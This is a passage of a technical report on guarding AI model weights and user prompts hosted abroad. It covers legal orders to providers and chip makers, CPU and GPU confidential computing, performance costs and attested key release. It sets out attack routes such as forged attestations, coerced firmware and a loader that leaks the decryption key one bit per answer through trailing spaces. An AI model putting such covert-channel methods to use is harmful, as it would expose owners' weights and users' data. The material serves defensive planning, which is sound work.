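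| | National security letter | Order for stored data under the CLOUD Act (2018) | Section 702 directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Communications companies, with similar laws for banks and credit agencies | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Communications providers, and since 2024 many firms with access to equipment that carries or stores communications |
| What it demands | Subscriber details and billing records | Data in the provider's possession, custody or control, even if stored abroad | Information, facilities or assistance needed to collect the communications of foreigners abroad |
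| Review | None beforehand, but the recipient can go to court | A judge issues the warrant for content | A special court approves the programme each year but not each target |
| Silence | Usually required, except towards lawyers and staff who must help | Only if a court orders it | Required |

Under the statute for communications companies, a national security letter can demand only customer and billing records, but people often credit it with the powers of a section 702 directive. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, for example, suggests that someone with a letter could get "everything" from a cloud company's lawyers, and could use another letter to make a processor maker disclose its signing keys. The author's broader worry still holds under section 702, because a directive can demand assistance as well as records.

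Under the CLOUD Act, an American provider can be ordered to hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad, so storing data in Frankfurt does not by itself keep it from the US government. The Act created no general duty to decrypt. If a provider holds only encrypted prompts, an order for the data it possesses yields only encrypted prompts. The Act also permits agreements that let foreign agencies send orders directly to American companies, and Australia has one. Australia's Department of Home Affairs recorded 100 applications for such orders for stored communications in 2024–25, the first year of use. A host country with an agreement can therefore send an order to a parent company in the United States without approaching its local staff.

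Section 702 is harder to plan around. Congress renewed it in April 2024 for only two years, so anyone relying on a description of the law written before April 2026 should check whether the section is still in force and how the current text defines a provider. It is also unclear from public rulings how far "assistance" could extend towards redesigning a product.

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that the US constitution would limit such demands. The paper discusses proposals to make cloud companies report on large AI training runs. A customer who uses encryption and confidential computing has taken deliberate steps to keep data private, which strengthens a claim that government access is an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. Forcing a company to write decryption tools would probably also violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. Neither argument would help customers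 in Europe much, because American courts have generally not extended the Fourth Amendment to foreigners abroad, and the free-speech claim belongs to the cloud company, which might prefer not to make it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed technical protections for data transfers in its 2021 recommendations. These followed a 2020 judgment in which the EU's top court found American surveillance safeguards inadequate. The Board accepted encrypted storage abroad if the keys stay under European control. But it could not envisage any effective technical measure for cases where a cloud provider needs readable data to do its work and is in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. It did not rule out that future technology might provide one.

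Running a language model on ordinary servers is such a case, since the server has to read the prompt. Confidential inference is the best available candidate for the technology the Board left room for. Lu reports that Microsoft and Amazon both promise that their staff have no access to customers' data in their confidential services. A regulator would still have to decide whether "no access" applies only to normal administration or also when the company is under orders. ANSSI does not trust the technology to withstand a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also American, so the government Europeans worry about has jurisdiction over both the cloud company and the chip maker.

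The legal pressure has eased for now. In 2023 the European Commission found American protections adequate for companies that join a transatlantic framework, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025. Transfers under the framework don't need extra technical measures. But EU courts struck down two earlier arrangements, and a European ministry may want protection that doesn't depend on the third one lasting. For such a customer, confidential inference on an American cloud is better than ordinary hosting but doesn't replace a European operator.

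### The Gulf campuses

In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American firms announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build the campus's first large cluster, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The procedure gives a less satisfying answer here, because the United Arab Emirates' 2021 data protection law exempts government bodies and data held by the security authorities, and so would not prevent an intelligence request.

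Ownership may matter more than any statute. When the companies announced the campus, G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser. A government with that connection to the company hardly needs a formal order to gain access to the site. An American operator provides some protection, because its head office could object and the US government would take an interest, but the local state can still compel the builder and many of the people on site. A prudent model owner would assume that the host will cooperate fully with the state, and would rely only on protections that would still work if it did.

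A draft law that Saudi Arabia's regulator published in April 2025 would create "data embassies", where a foreign country's law governs the data inside a Saudi facility. This would help against orders from courts and police, but less against a secret operation, since the building would still be on Saudi soil.

### Three cases

Lavabit was a small American email service that Edward Snowden used. In 2013 the FBI obtained orders requiring its owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private key that protected connections to the site. The key could expose the traffic of all roughly 400,000 users. Levison first supplied it as eleven pages of tiny print. After a judge imposed fines of $5,000 a day, he surrendered it in usable form and closed the company. He could not have handed over a copy of the key if hardware had generated it and blocked its export. The authorities might then have demanded new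 software, so a TEE key must also be tied to a particular software measurement.

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter employees involved no legal order. According to US prosecutors, a site reliability engineer named Ali Alzabarah looked up data from more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 on behalf of Saudi officials. He could see email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which can identify an anonymous critic. His job was to keep the service running, which didn't require any of this data. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him. A jury convicted a colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. Confidential inference imposes the kind of barrier that would have mattered here, because it lets the host's engineers restart a machine but not log in and read it. It would not have protected account records stored outside the TEE, which an AI service also keeps.

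Apple's arrangement in China comes closest to the example data centre. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud accounts, together with the encryption keys, to a state-owned company in Guizhou province. The New York Times reported in 2021 that state employees ran the machines and that Apple had given up the specialised key-storage hardware it used elsewhere. Apple replied that it still controlled the keys, and the newspaper found no proof that the government had read the data. The arrangement still left the encrypted files, the keys and the staff under one government's jurisdiction. Keeping the keys abroad would have protected the data most. A TEE alone would have protected it less, because whoever ran the local key service could have approved software that leaks it.

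The first and third cases were decided by where a key was held and who could be compelled to produce it. This supports keeping the authority to release keys outside the host country or spreading it over several countries.

### Orders to the chip maker

A model owner can move its administrators out of the local state's jurisdiction, but it has no control over where chip makers such as Intel are located. Every attestation relies on the chip maker's signatures, so an order to the maker could undermine the system even if every other part works.

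Intel engineers wrote in 2016 that for SGX, the company's older enclave technology, Intel creates a root provisioning key for each processor and keeps a copy. The processor uses that key to prove that it is genuine. Intel says it does not keep the processor's second root key, which protects stored data. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* assumes more broadly that Intel and AMD both still hold such keys, but that remains conjecture.

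Whether a chip maker has kept its chips' identity keys matters less than it might seem. A retained key would not decrypt a running server's memory, because the processor makes a fresh memory key each time it starts. It could help somebody forge an attestation, and the key-release service would then send the weights' key to an impostor. But a maker could do the same without a retained key, by certifying a new key as belonging to a genuine chip when no such chip exists, so deleting old keys wouldn't remove this power. A maker under orders could also sign weakened firmware, which is a form of coerced update.

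The nearest public precedent is a 2016 case in which an American judge ordered Apple to write and sign software that would disable the passcode limits on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, partly on the free-speech ground that Lu now defends, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone. No appeals court ruled on whether a company can be forced to use its signing key against its own product, so the question is still open in the United States, where it matters most.

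Australia's Act explicitly names manufacturers among those it can compel. However, its ban on systemic weaknesses covers any action that makes "systemic methods of authentication" less effective, and forging a chip's identity appears to be one such action. China has a less direct route, a 2021 rule that requires makers of network products to report newly found vulnerabilities to the government within two days, possibly before a fix exists. In July 2025, Chinese officials also summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied building any.

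The risk that a government will compel the chip maker is therefore mainly a concern when that government is American. The table applies the procedure to the example data centre.

| Person or firm | Power that matters | Legal route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technician at the data centre | Attach a device to a server, or let someone else do it | China: articles 7 and 14. Australia: possibly the ASIO statute. Elsewhere, often an order to the employer |
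| Data centre owner | Admit officers and steer the model to a chosen machine | China: articles 16 and 17. Australia: assistance notice. UAE: informal influence may be enough |
| Model owner's local subsidiary | Hand over credentials, technical documents or support access | China: article 14, which covers foreign firms' branches. Australia: assistance notice |
| Parent company abroad | Redesign or withdraw the service | Britain: capability notice. Australia: notice, with the foreign-law defence. US parent: CLOUD Act order for data it controls, or section 702 directive |
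| Key administrator abroad | Approve a loader that leaks the weights | The law of the administrator's own country. China also claims the help of its citizens abroad |
| Chip maker | Certify a false chip or sign weakened firmware | United States: untested. Australia: notice, probably blocked by the ban on systemic weaknesses |

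## Drawing the protected boundary around processors and accelerators

The local staff of the example data centre can reach every part of the server. What they can read depends on where the chips encrypt data, only restrict access to it, or do neither. A server for a large model typically has two CPUs and eight GPUs, and the weights pass through both kinds of chip.

### One block of weights and one prompt

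A block of weights starts as part of an encrypted file on disk. The confidential virtual machine (VM) reads the file, gets the key from the key-release service and decrypts the block in its own memory. It then re-encrypts the block with a key it shares only with the GPU and sends it over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its attached devices. The GPU decrypts the block and keeps it in its own memory while the inference service runs.

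If the user's software encrypted the prompt for the TEE, the confidential VM is the first machine in the data centre that can decrypt it. The VM splits the text into tokens and sends them to the GPUs. Each GPU holds part of the model, so the GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The GPUs return the answer to the VM, which encrypts it for the user.

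The table shows who could read the data at each point. The H100 is from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 is from the later Blackwell generation.

| Place | Ordinary server | Confidential mode, H100 | Confidential mode, B200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disk | Storage administrators, unless the owner encrypts the file | Nobody without the owner's key | Nobody without the owner's key |
| CPU memory | Hypervisor and host administrators | Software inside the VM | Software inside the VM |
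| PCIe link | Host administrators, or anyone with a bus analyser | Nobody, because the link carries ciphertext | Nobody, because the link carries ciphertext |
| GPU memory | Host administrators, through the GPU's control interface | Software the VM runs on the GPU; the data is plain text behind a firewall | Probably the same as the H100 |
| NVLink | Anyone who can tap the link | Anyone who can tap the link | Nobody, because the link carries ciphertext |

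One key protects a block of weights in its file, a second protects it in the VM's memory, and a third protects it on the link to the GPU. The model owner controls only the first. The hardware and its drivers generate the other two afresh, and no administrator needs to hold them.

### Hiding a virtual machine from its hypervisor

The hypervisor still decides when a confidential VM runs, which physical memory it gets and which virtual devices it sees. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX let the hypervisor do this without being able to read the VM's memory.

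*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's version. Each server chip contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. When a VM launches, the Secure Processor generates a random key for it and loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from memory. The controller encrypts whatever the VM writes to memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it back. A hypervisor that reads the same memory gets ciphertext, and it cannot read the key. Each time control passes to the hypervisor, the chip also encrypts the VM's registers, which hold the values the VM is working on.

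Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor tamper with memory it can't read. It could copy an encrypted page, wait for the VM to change that page, and then put the old copy back. The VM would decrypt the old copy without error and use stale data, such as a list of approved keys that still includes one the owner has removed. SEV-SNP prevents this with a Reverse Map Table, which records which VM owns each page of physical memory and the address where that VM expects to find it. The processor checks memory accesses against the table, blocks the hypervisor from writing to the VM's pages, and raises a fault if a page is mapped to the wrong address.

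Intel's TDX also gives each VM its own memory key. It relies on a small software module, signed by Intel, rather than a separate processor. The module runs in a processor mode the hypervisor can't enter. It controls how the VM's private memory maps to physical memory, so the hypervisor can change that mapping only by calling the module.

Both designs protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing AI software can therefore run in it unchanged, but this enlarges the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly and not be malicious for the protection to hold. Intel's older SGX protects a single program. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models in both SGX and TDX and found TDX considerably easier to work with, though this meant trusting a full Linux system.

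Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out that because AMD excludes physical attacks, it trusts the host to look after the hardware, even though it doesn't trust the host to run the hypervisor.

### Bringing the GPU inside

TDX and SEV-SNP normally treat attached devices as untrusted and block them from the VM's private memory, so a GPU starts outside the boundary. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, outline how NVIDIA's confidential mode brings it in. NVIDIA publishes few details, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the H100's design by instrumenting its open-source driver. They published the results as Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The process has six main steps:

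1. The host's administrator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU.
2. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. It then closes a firewall that blocks outside access to most of its control registers and to the protected part of its memory.
3. The driver inside the confidential VM and a small processor on the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared key over a line that others can overhear.
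4. The VM requests an attestation from the GPU. It checks that the chip is genuine, that the firmware is acceptable and that confidential mode is on.
5. The GPU starts accepting programs from the VM.
6. When the VM shuts down, the GPU wipes its memory and keys before another VM can use it.

A hostile host could skip the first step and leave confidential mode off. The VM would detect this at the fourth step and could withhold the weights.

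On the H100, the driver derives 44 keys from the secret agreed in step 3, with different keys for commands to the GPU, data travelling in each direction, and reports of memory errors. The VM and the GPU can't read each other's private memory, so they exchange data through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The VM encrypts a block of weights and places it there, and the GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its protected memory. The cipher adds a tag that reveals any alteration. Both sides also count messages, so an old message sent again fails the check.

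The H100 does not encrypt the weights in its own memory. Gu and colleagues explain that the memory chips sit inside the same sealed package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside it, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes as impractical. The H100 relies on access control instead. Confidential mode blocks the host's direct route into protected memory, disables the debugging port and the performance counters, and limits the server's remote-management processor to little more than basic health data.

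Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every position in the H100's 16-megabyte register space, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of positions returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. NVIDIA has not published what those positions contain, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

The CPU encrypts its memory, so an attacker who gets past its access checks and reads the memory chips still has only ciphertext. The GPU protects its memory with a firewall instead of encryption, and an attacker who gets past that firewall can read the weights. However, the CPU's memory usually sits on removable modules, whose wiring is much easier to reach than anything inside the GPU's package.

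### Blackwell and Rubin

Most large models need several GPUs. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for the H100 and other Hopper GPUs, called Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one confidential VM. But NVIDIA left the NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. During inference, this traffic consists mostly of intermediate results computed from users' prompts, so a tap on the links would threaten the prompts more directly than the weights.

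Blackwell has dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. It also supports TDISP, a protocol that would let the GPU reach the VM's memory directly over an encrypted link, without bounce buffers. The CPU, firmware and driver must also support TDISP. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that this support was not yet shipping for their B200 server.

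It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does. Asad and Grunseid also describe GPU memory as encrypted in their introduction, but they list only PCIe transfers, the command channel and NVLink as encrypted paths. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA, announce Blackwell's NVLink encryption but do not say that its memory is encrypted. NVIDIA would have little reason to leave memory encryption out of the announcement if Blackwell had it, so a planner should assume that Blackwell's memory is protected only by access control, like the H100's, unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

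Blackwell's successor, Rubin, extends the boundary from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs and the links between them. This would help with models that need more than eight GPUs. On current servers, confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so data sent to another server must pass through the CPUs at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones.

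Rubin also reduces the number of chip makers the model owner has to trust, because NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs in a Rubin rack. In a server with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, both kinds of chip handle readable weights, so a failure by either company is enough to expose them.

### Native protection and the bridge

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two ways of including an accelerator. The first is native support, where the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the strictest form, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights and the CPU just passes along the ciphertext, so a flaw in the CPU or the VM's operating system would not expose the weights. NVIDIA's GPUs use a less strict form, in which the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU's TEE.

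The other design, a bridge, is for accelerators that lack these features. It attaches the accelerator to the CPU's TEE, either through hardware rules that let only the TEE use the device or by treating the whole VM, including the accelerator, as the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "not airtight" because the CPU sends the weights and prompts to the accelerator unencrypted. Secrecy then depends on keeping everyone else off the connection, and they mention side channels as one way that protection could fail. The accelerator also needs memory encryption, isolation and a way to disable debugging. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the connection and read data directly from the device.

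The bridge is reasonable if the model owner trusts whoever controls the hypervisor and the building. In the example data centre, the model owner should insist on native support.

### Accelerators in late 2026

In a survey from early 2026, elsiejang1 found that among the accelerators American frontier developers used, only NVIDIA's GPUs had on-chip confidential computing. Google has since announced a competitor.

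| Accelerator | Protection on the chip | Link to the CPU | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Access control and attestation; Blackwell also encrypts NVLink | Encrypted | On sale |
| NVIDIA Rubin | One protected domain per rack | Inside the protected domain | NVIDIA's newest generation |
| AMD Instinct | No enclave of its own | Encrypted, through SEV-TIO | As of early 2026 |
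| Google TPU (Ironwood) | Secure boot and a root of trust, but no memory encryption | No confidential mode | On sale |
| Google TPU 8tx | Designed for confidential inference | Details not yet public | "Coming soon" |
| AWS Trainium | No memory encryption | Relies on AWS's Nitro System | As of early 2026 |

AMD's Instinct GPUs connect to an SEV-SNP virtual machine through SEV-TIO, AMD's implementation of TDISP. elsiejang1 classes this as a bridge. It is better than the bridge Pattern Labs and Anthropic had in mind because SEV-TIO encrypts the link, removing their main objection. The remaining weakness is that the GPU had no enclave to protect the data after it arrived.

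Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) had no confidential mode when elsiejang1 asked a Google representative in October 2025, although Google DeepMind had listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" among its highest security measures in May 2024. When Google extended Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a confidential AI service, to its own data centres, Google Cloud used Intel TDX and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Then, on 9 November 2026, Vahdat (2026) announced a TPU for confidential inference in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes TPU 8tx as a product for governments and regulated companies, but does not specify which memory or links the chip encrypts. The new system uses AMD EPYC host processors instead of Arm ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. EPYC is AMD's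 product line with SEV-SNP, so Google may intend to pair SEV-SNP with the TPU. It is too early to plan a deployment around TPU 8tx until Google publishes its threat model.

AWS's Nitro system instead moves networking, storage and management onto dedicated cards, leaving a minimal hypervisor that AWS staff can't log in to. A customer can also create a Nitro Enclave, a small isolated VM that has no storage and communicates only with the VM that created it. AWS bans operator access in its service terms, and an outside firm has reviewed the design. Nitro Enclaves have historically run only on the CPU. For Trainium, AWS offered attestation of the software before the weights are decrypted, but elsiejang1 found no sign of memory encryption on the chip.

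Nitro also requires trust in a different company. AWS designs the hardware, signs the attestations and runs the machines, whereas with TDX, Intel vouches for a machine that somebody else runs. Nitro can restrain a rogue AWS technician, but it offers much less protection against an order addressed to AWS itself.

### Fleets of mixed chips

AI developers increasingly run the same model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and AWS's Trainium and Inferentia, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to add chips from AMD and Broadcom to its NVIDIA fleet. Each kind holds the same weights, so an attacker can steal them from whichever is easiest to attack, even if it makes up only a tenth of the fleet.

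A mixed fleet is slightly less secure than its weakest chip. Suppose the chance of losing the weights in a given year is 1% on one kind of chip and 5% on another. If the two risks are independent, the chance for a fleet that uses both is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or about 6%.

A weak chip exposes only the prompts that pass through it. If a tenth of the chips in the fleet are weak and work is spread at random, about a tenth of prompts are at risk. But a hostile host that controls scheduling could send a particular user's prompts to the weak chips.

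The model owner can avoid the weakest-chip problem by withholding the key from any chip below a chosen standard and running only less sensitive models on those chips. elsiejang1 warns that this policy gets harder to maintain as fleets become more varied. A shortage of chips that meet the standard on a busy day would pressure the owner to make an exception.

### The cost in speed

Confidential mode slows a well-tuned service by a few per cent and a badly tuned one by more than a third. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel servers, and the smallest one on an H100 rented from Microsoft. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested newer models on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX, changing only whether confidential mode was on. NVIDIA published its own test of the later B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow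 You Down*.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU, SGX | Llama 2 7B | 4.8–6.2% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU, TDX | Llama 2 7B | 5.5–10.7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel CPUs, TDX | Llama 2 | 12.1–23.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | 34.4–38.9% |
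| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | About 1%, with a worst case of 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 2.8–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched software | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

Throughput fell by more than 2% in 12 of NVIDIA's 14 test settings, although the company advertises "98% of performance". A buyer should plan for the range in the table.

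On CPUs, much of the overhead comes from encrypting memory, and some comes from running in a virtual machine at all. An ordinary VM was already 1.8–5.4% slower than the bare machine. The overhead rose sharply when a model was spread over two CPUs, partly because the chips encrypt the traffic between them. The TDX driver also ignored settings for which CPU's memory to use, so data often crossed between the CPUs unnecessarily. SGX's overhead with two CPUs was even higher, at up to 230%.

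GPUs do arithmetic at almost full speed. The delays arise when the CPU sends work to the GPU, when the GPU returns results, and when GPUs exchange data.

The CPU starts each piece of GPU work by submitting a kernel, a small program that might do one matrix multiplication. On the B200, a submission takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command travels through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight requests at a time. Each step, which produces one token per request, needed about 185 submissions. At 12 extra microseconds each, these would add 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, which cut throughput by a third.

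The remedy is to record many kernels as a single "CUDA graph" that the CPU can submit all at once. In a synthetic test that recorded the whole step, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. Serving more users at once also helps, because each step does more work for the same delay.

The largest slowdown, 38.9%, came from reading results back. SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each new token to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode the copy forces the GPU to wait, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread removes almost all of this slowdown. The change was not yet standard in the main serving programs when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests, so an operator should check whether their serving program includes it before ordering more hardware.

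Software can reduce NVLink traffic but can't remove the overhead of encrypting it. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, under *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, promised encryption at "(near) line speeds". Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–18% loss of bandwidth, and small messages took about four times as long. The effect on users depends on how much the GPUs communicate. They exchange a lot of data at once when reading a prompt, but little when generating each token of the answer. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, throughput fell 14.4% for 256-token answers and, in repeated runs, about 3% for 2,048-token answers.

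Using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model also reduces the traffic. Four B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight on MiniMax-M2.7 and lost about half as much to encryption. Another option is to have each GPU handle whole requests and hold some of the model's specialised "expert" layers, instead of a slice of every layer. A model arranged this way lost only 1.9% with 32,000-token prompts, while a different model with its attention layers split across GPUs lost 14.5%.

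Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode, but the delay rarely matters. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second, compared with more than 50 without encryption. A 400-gigabyte model divided among eight GPUs puts 50 gigabytes on each. If the GPUs load in parallel, this takes about 14 seconds even at the slowest rate, and the weights then stay on the GPUs.

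None of these tests covers a model spread over several servers, where the ban on direct network access to GPU memory could add far more overhead. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time for attestation and for starting the confidential VM.

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU when serving few requests at a time, and the same at a batch size of 128. A model owner who runs a small model for a few users in a risky location could use only CPUs and avoid having to trust a GPU or its maker.

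### How many extra servers

A service that loses a fraction f of its throughput needs 1/(1 − f) times as many servers to do the same work. Suppose the example data centre needs 100 servers without confidential mode. The table shows how many it would need, rounded up, at four of the measured losses, each applied to the whole fleet.

| Situation | Throughput lost | Servers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
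| Patched software, long answers | 3% | 104 |
| Worst result in NVIDIA's test | 7.5% | 109 |
| Patched software, short answers | 14.4% | 117 |
| Unmodified software | 38.9% | 164 |

Adding the percentage lost underestimates the number of servers needed when the loss is large. In the last row it would give 139 servers, leaving the service about 15% short of the capacity it needs.

Restricting the weights to chips the owner trusts could easily cost more than the encryption. If 30 of the original 100 servers use an accelerator the owner won't trust, the owner has to replace the capacity of all 30, while running a well-tuned fleet in confidential mode takes four extra servers.

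## Releasing the decryption key only to verified software

Each time a server in the example data centre starts, the key-release service checks whether that server may read the model. A hostile host can try to obtain the decryption key by substituting another machine or program, or by altering messages on its network.

### The exchange in eight steps

The system uses envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The wrapping key stays in the key-release service. The steps below follow the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with GPU checks from NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

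1. The owner encrypts the weights with the data key before they leave home. The cipher adds a tag, so the loader will notice if the host has altered the file.
2. The service encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The host stores the wrapped key beside the weights, but a machine that copies both still needs the service to unwrap it.
3. The host starts a confidential VM containing the loader. It could start the loader in a debug mode that lets outsiders watch it, but the attestation reveals that setting and the service can refuse it at step 7.
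4. The hardware measures the software. A substituted program produces a different hash.
5. The loader makes a temporary key pair inside the TEE. The private key never leaves, so a substituted machine that merely passes messages along can't read the reply.
6. The service sends a nonce, a random number it uses only once. The chip signs an attestation containing the nonce, the measurement and the temporary public key. An attestation the host recorded yesterday has the wrong nonce, and the signature fails if the host swaps in its own public key.
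7. The service checks the CPU's and GPU's evidence against its policy. It rejects a server with no TEE, outdated firmware, a GPU with confidential mode off, and any measurement that nobody has approved.
8. The service unwraps the data key and returns it encrypted with the temporary public key. Only the TEE from step 5 can decrypt it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a large model's weights can exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely encrypt at once. AES-GCM, the usual choice, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so a one-terabyte file needs at least 15 separately encrypted pieces.

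At step 7, a shared nonce shows that the CPU and GPU evidence is fresh, but not that both chips are in the same server. A host could collect the GPU's evidence from another machine. To prevent this, the loader has to send the weights only over the encrypted link it set up with the GPU it checked.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a working version on Google's cloud. It protects a small private add-on to a public model, and both the add-on's owner and the user verify the server before sending it anything. Intel's attestation has a 64-byte field that software in the TEE can fill. The server fills it with

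d = SHA-512(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L))

where n is the 32-byte nonce, K is the server's public key, w identifies the workload and H(L) is a hash of the log of how the machine started. The other three values identify the protocol version, the session, and which of the two parties is asking. Changing any of them changes d. Here K belongs to the encrypted connection itself, so the owner can simply send the key over that connection.

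The verifiers accepted all 144 sessions over 12 restarts of one server. On another server, an automatic update changed three entries in the program that starts the operating system. The owner's verifier refused to release the key to that machine, even though Intel's records listed the platform as fully up to date. The refusal was correct, but it shows that a harmless update can stop the service until somebody approves the new measurements. Li and colleagues ran these tests on CPUs and tested a confidential GPU only separately, so they did not test verifying both chips together.

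A simpler design leaves out the key-release service. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the TEE publishes an attested public key and the developer encrypts the model for that TEE. This suits a single safety test, but a company with a hundred servers would have to encrypt a new copy of the model each time a server restarted.

### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

A model with one trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte. A 256-bit data key is 32 bytes, about 31 billion times smaller, and would fit in a text message if written in hexadecimal.

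Limits on outgoing traffic are a standard defence against theft of weights, and RAND's SL4 includes them. If a data centre can send out only one gigabyte a day, stealing a terabyte of weights takes about 1,000 days. But the host already has the encrypted weights and needs only the key. A loader that leaks the key could hide one bit of it in each answer, for example by adding or omitting a space at the end, and send a whole 256-bit key in 256 answers. No traffic limit that still lets the model answer questions would stop this.

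Changing the key afterwards doesn't help either. The host may have kept the old file, and the old data key will always open it. (A future break of the cipher would also open it.)

Two precautions make traffic limits useful again. First, the loader can erase the data key once it has decrypted the weights, so an attacker who breaks into the server a week later finds a terabyte of weights but no key. Second, the weights can go straight into the TEE over an encrypted connection whose temporary keys both ends discard, which avoids giving the host a reusable file. The host can record the traffic, but the data key alone won't decrypt the recording. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, sending the weights takes at least 13 minutes per server, or 23 hours for a fleet of 104. Neither precaution helps if the loader leaks the keys while loading the weights.

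### Where to put the key-release service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places.

| Place | Who could misuse the key | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host's cloud | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the owner's account | The company can bypass its own policies |
| The owner's machines elsewhere | The owner's administrators | The owner must secure the service and check attestations correctly |
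| Inside the TEE that runs the model | Anyone who defeats that TEE | The TEE may have nowhere to keep the key when it shuts down |

The host's own cloud is the most convenient place to run the key service. AWS's key service, for example, can already verify an attestation and encrypt its reply with the public key the attestation contains. But one company then runs the machine, holds the wrapping key and enforces the policy, so a government could gain control of all three with a single order.

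Microsoft began offering a partial alternative in July 2026. *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes how customers can keep a key on their own hardware outside Microsoft's data centres and disconnect it at any time. The preview covers only stored data and doesn't support every key operation, so a model owner can't assume it will release a key to an attested TEE.

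If the key-release service runs on the owner's machines abroad, local staff have nothing to hand over. The host government cannot easily reach the owner's administrators, but they can still edit the policy, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic are too optimistic when they write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing it. The host can cut the connection, which prevents new servers from starting.

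Putting the service inside the TEE comes closest to RAND's requirement for SL4, but it is awkward for a model running abroad because the wrapping key would be in a building the host controls and the owner would have no separate service to switch off. If the TEE keeps the key only in memory, a power cut could destroy it.

For the example data centre, the best choice is a service that runs in a TEE on the owner's premises, so that none of the owner's engineers can read the wrapping key. This still falls short of RAND's requirement.

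### An administrator who edits the policy

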